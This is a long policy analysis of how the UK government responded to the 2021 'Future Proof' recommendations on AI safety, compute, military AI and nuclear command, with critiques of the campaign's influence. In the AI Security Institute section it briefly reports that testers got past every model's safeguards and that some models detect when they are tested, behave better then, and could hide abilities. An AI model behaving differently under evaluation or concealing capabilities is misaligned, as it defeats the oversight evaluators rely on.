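Alignment research looks for ways to train a system to learn what its designers want, which would prevent problems like the altered satisfaction scores. Robustness research deals with the risk that a system may work well on examples like those in its training but fail on others, especially inputs designed to fool it. Interpretability research tries to work out what is happening inside a system, so that people can find a fault before it causes harm. Assurance research looks for evidence that a system will work safely. Engineers can often provide strong evidence for conventional software, but Ord and colleagues noted that the usual methods do not work on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, in which a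 system learns its own rules from data.

The money could go through the Alan Turing Institute, a new research hub on autonomous systems at Southampton, or the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a new £800 million body for ambitious science. The researchers did not say how to divide it among the four areas. As they pointed out, the world spent far less on AI safety than private investors were spending to make AI more capable. That gap does not show how much Britain should have spent, because a field with few trained researchers cannot use a large budget well straight away.

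They also argued that safety research would make Britain more competitive, since countries and companies would want to buy safe systems. That demand gives companies a good reason to pay for some of the work themselves, as a carmaker might fund research into cars that recognise pedestrians in fog. The case for public money is stronger for research that no customer is asking for yet. Alignment research, which includes methods for controlling systems more intelligent than people, therefore probably had the best claim to public funding.

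### What the National AI Strategy promised

Three and a half months after *Future Proof*, the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) set out a ten-year plan to make Britain an "AI superpower". Most of it was about skills, business and growth, but near the end the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. The idea of "non-aligned" AI was the researchers' own, and they used almost the same word for it.

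An earlier passage was more cautious. It said that since the 1950s people had kept promising great advances in AI that always stayed "about 20 years away", and that the government's first concern would be existing systems. But it also said that worry about AI safety was not confined to the fringes of the field, and that it was critical to monitor the technology's development and steer it in a peaceful, human-aligned direction.

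In a joint statement on behalf of their two institutes' field, Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh called this attention to longer-term challenges "particularly pleasing". The UK Government had also set out some actions. The Office for AI, the team in charge of AI policy, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety, including how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would monitor progress in AI in a "more precise and timely" way. They would also work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers to learn how to prevent catastrophic risks.

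None of these actions had a budget or staffing figure. But some had deadlines, and ten months later the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2022), a progress report also called the AI Action Plan, described what departments had done.

| Promise in September 2021 | Deadline | In the progress report of July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the horizon for AI safety problems | 6 months | no mention |
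| Assess long-term AI safety and risks across government | none | no mention |
| Monitor progress in AI more closely | none | no mention |
| Learn how to prevent catastrophic risks | 12 months or more | no mention |
| Review the country's computing needs for AI | 6 months | one study done, larger review under way |

Officials may have done some of the work without reporting it, especially anything that involved the security services. But the progress report was long and generous in what it counted, including even a new map of English crops made with the help of AI, so it would surely have mentioned a horizon-scanning team if one had existed. The UK Government did say it was collecting data on the size of the AI industry, but this monitored companies and jobs rather than what the technology could do.

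In a joint paper in early 2022, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its partners welcomed the sentence about AGI but did not treat the promises as action. They asked again for progress tracking and more technical experts.

### The review of computing

The request on computing made more progress than the others because ministers had economic reasons to care about it. In the same month as the strategy, the UK Government's *Large-scale computing* (2021) reported that Britain's most powerful computer ranked only 37th in the world. It belonged to the Met Office, which needed it for weather forecasting. The government accepted that the country was behind the United States, China, Japan and Germany, and that the gap between large companies and researchers was growing.

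In June 2022 the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, announced a wider review at London Tech Week, led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google (ITPro, *UK gov to launch ten-year compute review*). The UK Government's *Future of Compute Review* (2022) covered every kind of large-scale computing, so AI safety was a small part of it.

The researchers used the review to bring up monitoring again. One submission, also titled *Future of compute review*, argued that computing power is much easier to monitor than the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and talent, because it is easy to count and comes from few suppliers. It proposed tiers of oversight based on how much computing a project used, and said this would help ministers keep their promise to assess long-term risks. *Future Proof* had treated computing only as something to give researchers.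 The submission improved on this, because a government that provides computing, or knows who is buying it, can also learn who is building the largest systems.

The review was still going on at the end of 2022. By then the Treasury had agreed to extend tax relief for research to the cost of data and cloud computing. This helped companies that paid for their own computing but did not give academics free computing.

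### The regulation paper of July 2022

On the day of the progress report, ministers also published their first detailed thoughts on regulating AI, in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022). They proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, should regulate AI under a common set of principles, with no new law at first. Regulators were to concentrate on "high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

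Misaligned AGI was certainly hypothetical, but Nadine Dorries, the secretary of state who introduced the paper, had also signed the foreword to the strategy that took it seriously. The two positions are compatible if different parts of government handle different risks. A medicines regulator can reasonably worry about faulty scanners and not human extinction if somebody else in government is responsible for extinction risks, but in July 2022 there was little sign that anybody was.

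The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport also wanted to regulate how people used AI, not the technology itself. That works for a system built to read X-rays but less well for a general-purpose one, because some of the dangers the researchers feared come from how a company trains it, before anybody has chosen a use for it. The department accepted that existing law might not cover future risks, and that developers might need more incentive to make their systems safe and robust. It promised a fuller white paper by the end of the year, but the paper did not come out until March 2023.

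### The four grades

All four requests had received encouraging responses by the end of 2022, but none had led to the team, scheme, computing or research programme the researchers wanted.

| Request | What officials said | Money and staff | Grade on 31 December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track progress in AI | they would monitor it more closely | no new team announced | acknowledged |
| Bring in technical experts | they would assess the government's expertise | no scheme like TechCongress | acknowledged |
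| Free computing for researchers | universities were falling behind companies | a review, and tax relief for companies | acknowledged |
| More safety research | a new national research programme would support safety | £8.5 million for AI ethics and regulation | acknowledged |

The last grade is the hardest to decide. The UK Government reported more money for AI fellowships and the Alan Turing Institute, some of which may have supported work on robustness or interpretability. The new £8.5 million programme, funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council, was about ethics and law. None of the announced money was specifically for the technical research that *Future Proof* had described.

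### The AI Security Institute

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month before the cut-off for these grades. Its release surprised governments, which hurried to respond, much as Whittlestone and Clark had predicted. In April 2023 British ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on the kind of large, general-purpose model behind ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

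The institute is a far bigger version of the monitoring team. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, 110 times what *Future Proof* had asked for. It is part of the science department, so the government does the core of the work itself. The institute tests new models repeatedly to see how their abilities change, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30. It found that the best models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level cyber-security tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its staff also found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested, though this was taking longer than before.

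The institute differs from the 2021 plan in two important ways. It has tested some models before their release, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Companies first gave it this access voluntarily. It also does much less on everyday harms. When ministers renamed it, they said it would concentrate on threats such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons and would not focus on bias, the subject of Whittlestone and Clark's most detailed example.

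This kind of monitoring has also become harder because some recent models can detect when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in ordinary use. This problem affects tests of whether a model can do something dangerous less than tests of whether it would, but a model could also hide an ability.

The institute also did most of what the researchers had wanted their scheme for experts to do inside government. It advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay, and hired people from leading AI companies and universities. This addressed the salary problem more directly than a fund would have. But the institute's staff work for ministers, so it did not give MPs experts of their own.

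Safety research also received substantial funding. In 2024 ARIA, one of the funders *Future Proof* had suggested, began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to find mathematical guarantees that an AI system would behave safely. This is close to the request for research on assurance. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund with backing from other governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects.

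### National computers for AI research

In March 2023, the Future of Compute Review recommended a national AI Research Resource, a set of powerful computers for researchers. The government published the review alongside a £900 million commitment to computing, according to techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*. Most of the money was for an exascale machine, which can do a billion billion calculations a second and is useful for many sciences besides AI.

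In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023) welcomed the AI resource, which several of them had supported in evidence. But they called the review a missed opportunity to lead in compute governance, using control over computing power to make AI development safer. Ministers had taken up the part of the argument that helped British science but not the part about oversight.

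Government funding for AI computing was not secure. In November 2023 ministers raised the budget for the AI Research Resource to £300 million, more than eight times the annual fund that *Future Proof* had proposed. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £800 million for the exascale machine in Edinburgh and a further £500 million for AI computing, saying that its predecessor had never properly funded them. In January 2025, responding to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, it promised a long-term strategy for computing and planned to make the AI Research Resource twenty times larger by 2030. That June it revived the Edinburgh machine with £750 million.

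The largest computer in the resource, Isambard-AI, opened fully in Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million, has 5,448 specialised Nvidia chips, and ranked 11th in the world that summer. A smaller machine, Dawn, is in Cambridge, where the government announced a £36 million expansion in January 2026. British researchers can apply to use these computers for free, and the AI Security Institute has priority access. Safety researchers outside the institute have to compete for time with scientists designing drugs or modelling the climate, and with small companies developing products.

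## Keeping military AI safe and out of nuclear command

The British armed forces were already adopting AI when *Future Proof* came out. In November 2020 the government had announced £16.5 billion of extra defence spending and a new agency for military AI. In May 2021 soldiers used AI on a British Army operation for the first time, to sort data on terrain and speed up planning, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022).

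Ord and colleagues wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command and to make its other military uses safer rather than stop them. They proposed regular testing, a better definition of autonomous weapons and a regulator for military software. The testing and the regulator would have cost £5.2 million a year.

### False alarms in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of people, sensors, computers and radio links that supports any decision to use nuclear weapons. It has to detect an attack, give the leader reliable information and options, and carry a genuine order to the weapons crew while blocking a false one. In Britain, only the Prime Minister can authorise a launch. The missiles are on submarines, one of which is always on patrol.

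Ord and colleagues argued from the history of nuclear near misses but did not describe any. The best known happened in September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

Even a very good warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is one in a million. (These numbers are invented.) The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. When it sounds the alarm, the chance that the attack is real is:

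(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

So 99 out of 100 alarms would be false, and safety would depend on someone doubting them. In a crisis, an alarm would be more likely to be real, but people would also be more inclined to believe it.

AI could make that doubt harder. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, points out that developers have little real data to train such a system on, so it might do well in simulations and fail in a real emergency. An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Faster analysis could leave leaders less time to think or telephone the other side, and officers under pressure might trust a machine's advice because it seemed objective.

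The argument for some automation is that it could also catch mistakes. The UK Ministry of Defence thought AI might allow more complex modelling and better-informed decisions, and so reduce the risk of miscalculation. In the invented example, if a second check passed 99% of real attacks but only 1% of false alarms, an alarm that passed both checks would have about a 50% chance of being real. But this works only if the two checks fail for different reasons, and two systems trained on the same simulations might make the same mistake.

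Ord and colleagues said AI would raise the risk of an accidental launch "without proportional benefits", but they did not examine the benefits. Their conclusion is easier to defend for Britain than for some other countries. A hidden submarine should survive a first strike, so a Prime Minister can wait to be sure and gains little from a faster warning, whereas a country with missiles in fixed silos might lose them by waiting. The danger of a hasty launch is therefore greater abroad, so the request that Britain promote the rule internationally was at least as important as the request that it adopt the rule itself.

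The researchers also wanted Britain to promise not to conduct cyber operations, even to gather intelligence, against the nuclear command systems of countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A country that found an intruder in its network might fear that someone was about to disable its nuclear weapons, and launch them before that happened. The promise would have covered Russia and China but not India, Pakistan or Israel, which never signed the treaty. It would have deprived Britain of intelligence that might be reassuring in a crisis, and nobody could have verified that Britain was keeping it. Britain had made no such promise publicly by the end of 2022.

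### Human control is a weaker promise

In its AI strategy, published on 15 June 2022, the ministry promised that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", Britain's nuclear weapons would remain under human political control at all times, and it encouraged other nuclear states to promise the same. The quoted phrase leaves room for AI in the systems from which Ord and colleagues wanted to exclude it.

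Six weeks later Britain made a more detailed commitment with France and the United States in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that August's NPT conference. The three countries said they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise from the decision itself to the information behind it, such as a warning of attack.

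The table shows what each promise would allow, on a plain reading of the words.

| Use of AI | No AI in nuclear command | British strategy, June 2022 | Three-country paper, July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides to launch | no | no | no |
| AI warns the Prime Minister of an attack, and nobody checks the warning | no | apparently yes | no |
| AI carries out the Prime Minister's order with nobody else involved | no | unclear | no |
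| AI warns of an attack, and an officer checks the warning | no | yes | yes |
| AI recommends a response, and the Prime Minister decides | no | yes | yes |

The promises differ most in the last two rows. A Prime Minister could keep full legal control and still order a launch because an AI system had misread the data and a tired officer had agreed with it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes a person "in the loop", who must approve an attack, from one "on the loop", who can only step in to stop it. Having a person in the loop is much safer, but that person may still lack the time or independent information to question the AI system's output.

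Ord and colleagues blurred the distinction themselves. They said an American commission on AI had made a similar recommendation, but the passage they quoted asked the United States only to affirm that humans alone could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

A total ban is difficult to define because it requires deciding where nuclear command ends. AI might help protect a military network from hackers or forecast the weather for a submarine base, and it is not obvious that either should count as nuclear command. The ministry could have named particular jobs that AI must never do, such as judging whether an attack is under way or confirming that a launch order is genuine. That would have been stricter than requiring human control and easier to define than a ban on all AI. Outsiders still could not have inspected the software, which is presumably why Ord and colleagues wanted an official to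 work out first how Britain could make its promise credible.

This recommendation counts as partly adopted. Britain made a weaker promise than the researchers wanted and pressed other countries to make the same one. The three governments called their promise consistent with long-standing policy, so it probably changed little inside the British system.

### Testing systems throughout their lives

Ord and colleagues wanted experts to test military computer and AI systems during development, training and early use, then at regular intervals, and again before the systems were retired. Friendly hackers would attack the software and hardware, try to trick the staff, and create conditions meant to confuse the AI. They also wanted military exercises to include such attacks, in line with their request for red-teaming across government.

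Testing a system once before purchase is not enough, because an update can introduce a new fault and an enemy can change its camouflage. Old equipment is also worth testing, because it may still connect to newer systems after people have stopped maintaining it.

The most useful part of the request may have been about incentives. A team that has spent years on a project, or a company hoping for the next contract, has reasons to play down faults. Testers therefore need to gain from finding problems, and someone needs the power to delay a system that fails. Ord and colleagues recognised that testers need this incentive but did not say who would have the power to delay a system.

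The proposed £200,000 a year looks far too low. At the average cost per head in Ord's three lines of defence, it would have paid for about two people, who could have written standards and coordinated the work but not tested the armed forces' systems themselves.

In the strategy, the ministry accepted that enemies might poison its data or corrupt hardware in its supply chain. It promised a centre to assess and reduce weaknesses in AI systems, and gave companies and academics more access to its facilities for testing. The strategy's companion policy, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), set out ethical principles for using AI. The government's data ethics centre had helped write them, as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) explains.

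These were sensible promises, but the ministry gave its commands and departments until mid-December 2022 to respond to the strategy. It had not announced a programme of repeated testing like the one Ord and colleagues described, so the request counts only as acknowledged.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition that Ord and colleagues wanted to change came from the ministry's guidance on drones. Under it, a system counted as autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", could choose a course of action without depending on human oversight, and acted to bring about a desired result.

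Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has used the simpler test of whether a weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. No operator chooses the particular radar, so the Harpy meets the American test, but it fails the British one because it cannot understand its commander's intentions.

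Ord and colleagues claimed that the British definition was "almost meaningless" because no system then under research or development could meet it. If "understanding" in the definition means grasping a commander's purpose as a good officer would, the claim was almost certainly right in 2021. The ministry's own 2022 scale of autonomy supports this reading, since it placed general AI only at the highest level.

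The claim was too strong if a system only had to turn a general instruction into a suitable plan. Language models could already write crude plans of this kind. Within a year, researchers at Google had linked one to a robot that could respond to a remark about a spilled drink by fetching a sponge. These were not weapons, but the claim covered research as well as finished products, and nobody outside government could check secret projects. By 2026, AI agents routinely worked out long series of steps from a short instruction, so a machine that met the looser reading was no longer hard to imagine.

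The definition would have been poor even if many machines could meet it, because it was based on a machine's intelligence, while the main worry was that no human would be making the choice. A simple weapon that picks its own targets can kill the wrong people because it understands so little. The definition also set such a high standard that ministers could oppose fully autonomous weapons without giving up anything they were likely to build.

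A broad definition of autonomous weapons would include defensive guns such as the Royal Navy's Phalanx, which can fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. It is reasonable to worry that a treaty banning everything in the category would make ships less safe, but a government can define a weapon as autonomous and still argue for allowing it.

In 2022 the ministry said weapons that identify, select and attack targets needed human involvement suited to the circumstances, which was much closer to the language other countries used. The ministry also said it was open to codes of conduct and new reporting arrangements at the UN talks on these weapons, but still held that existing humanitarian law was the best way to regulate them. It did not adopt a new definition, so this request also counts as acknowledged.

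### A regulator for military software

The Defence Safety Authority already had separate regulators for land equipment, explosives, medical services and nuclear safety. Ord and colleagues wanted to add a Defence Software Safety Authority for systems that used AI or acted autonomously. It would have issued binding rules, hired people who could judge the limits of new systems, and made senior officials answer for mistakes in buying those systems. At the Defence Safety Authority's cost per head, £5 million a year would have paid for nearly 60 staff.

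Software is a good candidate for its own regulator because the same program can run in a truck, a ship and a drone, and one fault can appear in all of them at once. But a vehicle and its software have to be safe together. If one regulator approved the brakes and another approved the program that applied them, each might assume the other had checked whether the two worked together safely. The ministry could have avoided this by putting software specialists in the existing regulators, but those regulators would then have competed for the same scarce people.

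In its strategy, the ministry instead said there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". A policy unit and a new Defence AI Centre would jointly keep the work coherent, and two senior leaders would oversee it. The centre's job was largely to help the forces develop and use AI, so it was a poor substitute for an independent regulator. The ministry did warn against a "race to the bottom" on safety, and said its planning should consider extreme and even existential risks from AI. The grade is again "acknowledged" because the ministry accepted the concern but did not create the authority.

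### Where British policy stands in 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence issued rules for military AI before there was a regulator. Its *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers safety, security and assurance throughout the life of an AI system. It is a Joint Service Publication, the form of regulation that Ord and colleagues had asked for, and it also meets part of their request on testing.

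Britain has made less progress on the definition. A Lords committee asked for a working definition of autonomous weapons in December 2023, but ministers did not adopt one in their reply, *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*. Internationally, UN talks ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop regulations by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

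The weaker norm, that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, has spread. By July 2026, all five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, along with India and Pakistan, had made some statement in favour of human control, according to the Arms Control Association. But they had not agreed what AI would be allowed to do in nuclear weapons systems, and the major powers were not discussing how to enforce human control.

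Britain has also made clear that it wants to keep its options open. It voted against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that used AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. It did not call for AI to be kept out of these systems, and it noted Britain's earlier promise. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated that promise but objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI.

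The 2026 NPT conference ended without an agreed document, after negotiators had dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command from the draft. InDepthNews reported that only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier drafts. At a meeting that December, 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that Britain and the other eight nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting.

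## How far the researchers caused the changes, and objections to their influence

Several government decisions in 2021 and 2022 resembled what the researchers had asked for. Officials may have listened to them, or may have drawn similar conclusions from Covid-19 on their own.

The researchers are more likely to have influenced a change if they asked for it beforehand, its wording or details match their request, officials named them as a source, and nothing else is enough to explain it.

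Shared wording is stronger evidence of influence when the words are unusual. In an invented example, a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the researchers influenced a document. If a stock phrase would appear in 80% of the documents they influenced and 60% of the others, finding it raises that chance to only 57%. If a rare phrase would appear in 40% of the documents they influenced and 5% of the others, finding it raises the chance to 89%.

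### Three changes put to the test

| | "Catastrophic-impact" events in the Integrated Review, March 2021 | Five-year risk assessment, 2022 | "Non-aligned" AI in the National AI Strategy, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier request | yes, but not in *Future Proof* | yes | yes |
| Matching details | a common idea | closer to the Lords committee's request | close |
| Officials named the researchers | in a private letter about the whole review | no | no |
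| Other possible causes | Covid-19 | Covid-19, the Royal Academy of Engineering, earlier practice | AI companies and other scientists |
| Influence | possible | indirect and shared | probable |

Hilton and Baylon's 2020 paper on risk management may have inspired the Integrated Review's reference to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events". Brian and Hilton, in their 2021 impact report for the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations, wrote that the paper had apparently reached John Bew, who led the review. The Deputy National Security Adviser later wrote to thank Hilton for contributing to the review. *Future Proof* quotes the same phrase, but it cannot have inspired the review because it came out almost three months later.

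The letter suggests that officials took the paper seriously, but it does not link Hilton to this phrase. Risk managers had been writing about unlikely, high-impact events for years, and government scientists had published a review of them in 2012. Ministers had also learned from a year of Covid-19 that a rare disaster could be catastrophic.

The origin of the longer risk assessment is easier to trace, but mainly to people other than the researchers. The researchers and their allies wanted to look much further ahead than five years. In May 2021 the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse, in a speech that the APPG's staff had helped to draft, called for a national risk assessment covering 25 years. The Lords committee asked for the five-year assessment, along with a separate one covering 15 years. In the House of Lords debate of January 2023, the minister said the committee and the Royal Academy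 of Engineering had informed the changes.

The researchers had some influence through the committee. The minister called Lord Rees the father, "or perhaps grandfather", of its report, and one member recalled joining partly because of Lord Rees's writing, hoping to tackle existential risks such as AI. But Patrick Vallance, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, had also told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". Officials had looked five years ahead until 2019, so they may have needed little persuading to do so again.

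Lord Robertson, another committee member, expected ministers to reply that the reforms were already under way. He said that if they were, nobody had mentioned it during the inquiry. His complaint about the government's lack of urgency is fair, but officials had already commissioned the Academy's review of their method and received it in September 2021, three months before the committee reported. They knew the method needed attention, though the committee may have pushed them to change it more.

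The closest match to the researchers' proposals is in the National AI Strategy. *Future Proof* had asked for research on aligning AI with human goals, closer monitoring of progress in AI and more technical expertise in government. In the strategy, published three and a half months later, the government included a sentence about non-aligned AI, promised to monitor progress more closely and planned to assess its own expertise. Three matches in a short passage are unlikely to be chance, and Covid-19 does not explain why ministers would worry about artificial general intelligence.

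The sentence on non-aligned AI cites no source, and officials may have started drafting it before June. The idea of alignment was also familiar at AI companies, including DeepMind in London. The wider field of AI safety almost certainly influenced the sentence, and *Future Proof* probably did too. Supporters of the campaign have cited the sentence as proof that *Future Proof* shaped policy at the highest levels. Even if they are right about its origin, officials had reported little action on it by the end of 2022.

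### Claims by the groups and their funders

Much of the evidence for influence comes from the people credited with it. Brian and Hilton at least tried to estimate what would have happened without them. Their best British example was the Integrated Review's promise to "review our approach to risk assessment", which followed a private commitment Cabinet Office staff had sent Hilton four months earlier. They gave the APPG 85% of the credit and estimated a 67% chance that the change depended on its work.

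Before writing their paper, the researchers would have put the chance of a review happening without their campaign at under 10%. They raised it to about a third because they had succeeded so easily that officials might have been planning one anyway. This reasoning is good, and it exposes a problem with their main advice to other campaigners, which was to seek changes that officials are likely to accept. Campaigners who follow this advice will probably succeed more often, but it will be harder to tell whether they made any difference.

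The APPG's report also claimed a major policy success for roughly every £35,000 spent. One was a plan for a Future Generations Commissioner in Scotland, for which Brian and Hilton gave the group 95% of the credit. By December 2025, Sam Hilton considered a new commissioner "somewhat unlikely". The report said that everyone who answered a survey thought the group had helped their work, but the percentages are consistent with a sample of eleven people, all from the group's own network.

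The two claimed less credit for Penny Mordaunt's speech on resilience in July 2021. She mentioned FHI by name and, in their view, borrowed central themes from *Future Proof*. But they called their role unclear and "likely small" because they had no evidence that their work had caused the speech.

CSER (2022) reported that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had met Mordaunt and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, and that people at the highest levels had responded well to *Future Proof*. A meeting is evidence of access, but Mordaunt might have changed nothing as a result. In the 2025 retrospective, Hilton criticised policy groups, including those in the effective altruism movement, for counting meetings and newspaper mentions as impact.

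The funders' assessments add little evidence. Founders Pledge recommended the APPG for its "concrete preliminary impact" on policy, but its list of achievements largely repeats the APPG's own. It describes the launch of the risk paper and notes that the government has "since" promised a review, but leaves out Brian and Hilton's estimate that this might have happened anyway.

Other critics of British emergency planning had wanted similar reforms, mostly because of concerns that had little to do with human extinction. Oliver Letwin, a former minister for resilience, had written a book about a national failure of the internet and electricity supply. Lord Harris chaired the National Preparedness Commission, and he and eight of its other members gave evidence to the Lords committee. Moosa Qureshi, an NHS doctor, had used legal challenges to get the government to release reports of earlier pandemic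 exercises. These critics' networks overlapped somewhat with the campaign, since Lord Rees also sat on the commission.

Britain would probably have reformed its risk assessment without the researchers, given the pressure from these critics and from Covid-19. The researchers most plausibly contributed to the creation of the Lords committee, which Lord Rees and the APPG had proposed, and to the attention given to advanced AI. Looking back, Hilton judged the overall changes "incremental, although not transformative" and thought that more work on specific risks might have achieved more.

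### Toby Ord in the Prime Minister's speech

The campaign's most famous mention came in Boris Johnson's speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2021 (Johnson 2021, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*). Johnson borrowed an analogy from *The Precipice*. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and humans have existed for about 200,000, so if a million years were an 80-year life, humanity would be 16. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord" as saying that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble", but did not name the book.

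The rest of the speech was about climate change and the COP26 summit that Britain was about to host. Johnson asked countries to act on "coal, cars, cash and trees". He mentioned AI once, as a way to improve food production, and did not mention engineered pandemics. Johnson used Ord's image of a reckless teenager to argue for action on climate change, which Ord considered much less likely than AI to end humanity's future, and which *Future Proof* had left to others.

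The quotation shows that Johnson or a speechwriter knew Ord's work and thought naming an Oxford philosopher would help the speech. This recognition may have helped the researchers get meetings, but it is not evidence that Johnson accepted Ord's estimates or changed any policy because of them.

### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, agreed that studying global catastrophes was vital but argued that the field's dominant approach rested on unusual values and poor methods.

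Cremer and Kemp traced those values to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring forms of life beyond the human. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, including that of people who do not yet exist. Strong longtermists think that, in some situations, people should choose whatever is best for the distant future. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe would include even a fair and sustainable world that lasted a billion years without much new technology, though few people would put that in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

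The campaign's best reply is that most of its recommendations do not depend on these beliefs. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic killing everyone this century is only 1 in 3,000. In a population of 67 million, that averages about 220 British deaths a year, which would justify some spending on prevention even without counting people not yet born.

Many of the reforms would also help in ordinary emergencies. Lord Mair told the Lords that flooding during Storm Desmond in 2015 cut off electricity to 61,000 properties around Lancaster. Many people went to the hospital's emergency department because they could not reach their doctor or pharmacy, and some nursing homes had no backup power. Someone who checked whether different organisations' plans worked together would be useful in a flood like that, whatever their views on the distant future.

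This reply is convincing for pandemic planning and the three lines of defence, but less so for the campaign's choice of priorities. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably put more effort into heatwaves or climate change and less into advanced AI.

Cremer and Kemp's objection to the field's methods is more damaging to *The Precipice* than to *Future Proof*. They wrote that researchers tend to take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. This favours dangers such as AI, where there is little evidence to limit speculation, over climate change, where there is a lot. Disaster specialists instead look at how a hazard interacts with people's exposure and vulnerability and with the response to it. For example, a fairly small volcanic eruption could do enormous damage if it hit vital infrastructure.

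Cremer and Kemp also doubted that anyone could check estimates like Ord's one in six, and worried that a number would make a personal judgement look scientific. *Future Proof*, which left out Ord's caveats, is open to that criticism. But the campaigners also asked officials to measure vulnerability and to plan for one failure causing another, as in a long blackout, and Cremer and Kemp wanted much the same.

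In the 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp objected that *Future Proof* recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They suspected that the field assumed nobody could stop a powerful technology, and cited as a counterexample a 1976 convention that seems to have curtailed military research on changing the weather. Safety research is useful whether or not governments slow AI down, as the campaigners could answer, but none of the 19 recommendations in *Future Proof* would have slowed civilian AI, so ministers who relied on it would not have been offered that option.

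### Advice without a public vote

Cremer and Kemp also thought it undemocratic for a small, similar group of experts to influence decisions that affect everyone. They named CLTR as a route by which such experts reached the British government. They wanted citizens' assemblies to debate the field's recommendations, and feared that governments might use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. (None of the 19 recommendations asked for such powers, and CSER researchers had urged caution about them in 2021.)

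In the campaign's defence, the government had invited anyone to submit evidence, and Parliament published much of what the researchers sent. Elected ministers took the decisions and turned down some of the biggest requests. The reforms also had cross-party support. In the Lords debate, Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat peers all welcomed the new Resilience Framework, and Labour's spokesperson noted the "high levels of agreement on all sides". However, several of the peers were praising their own committee's work, and agreement among peers does not show that the public consented.

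This defence holds for the Lords inquiry and the public consultations, but not for private briefings, CLTR's main method, because outsiders could not see or challenge what CLTR told officials. A citizens' assembly would be a cumbersome way to decide whether the Cabinet Office needs a Chief Risk Officer, but a good way to find out how much people would pay to prevent disasters that may never happen.

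### A small circle of donors

The field's money came from a few very rich people. Cremer and Kemp noted that Jaan Tallinn, who made his money in technology, had co-founded CSER and that Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. FHI had received money from Musk and from Open Philanthropy, founded by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tiratelli's *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up* (2023) traced much of the APPG's and CLTR's money to the same circle. A Cabinet Office source told Tiratelli of a "revolving door" between the research centres and the civil service.

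Tiratelli, a sociologist who has followed effective altruism's advice on giving since 2014, was not wholly hostile to the movement. Tiratelli mainly complained that effective altruists kept choosing market-friendly policies. The main example was housing, which had little to do with this campaign.

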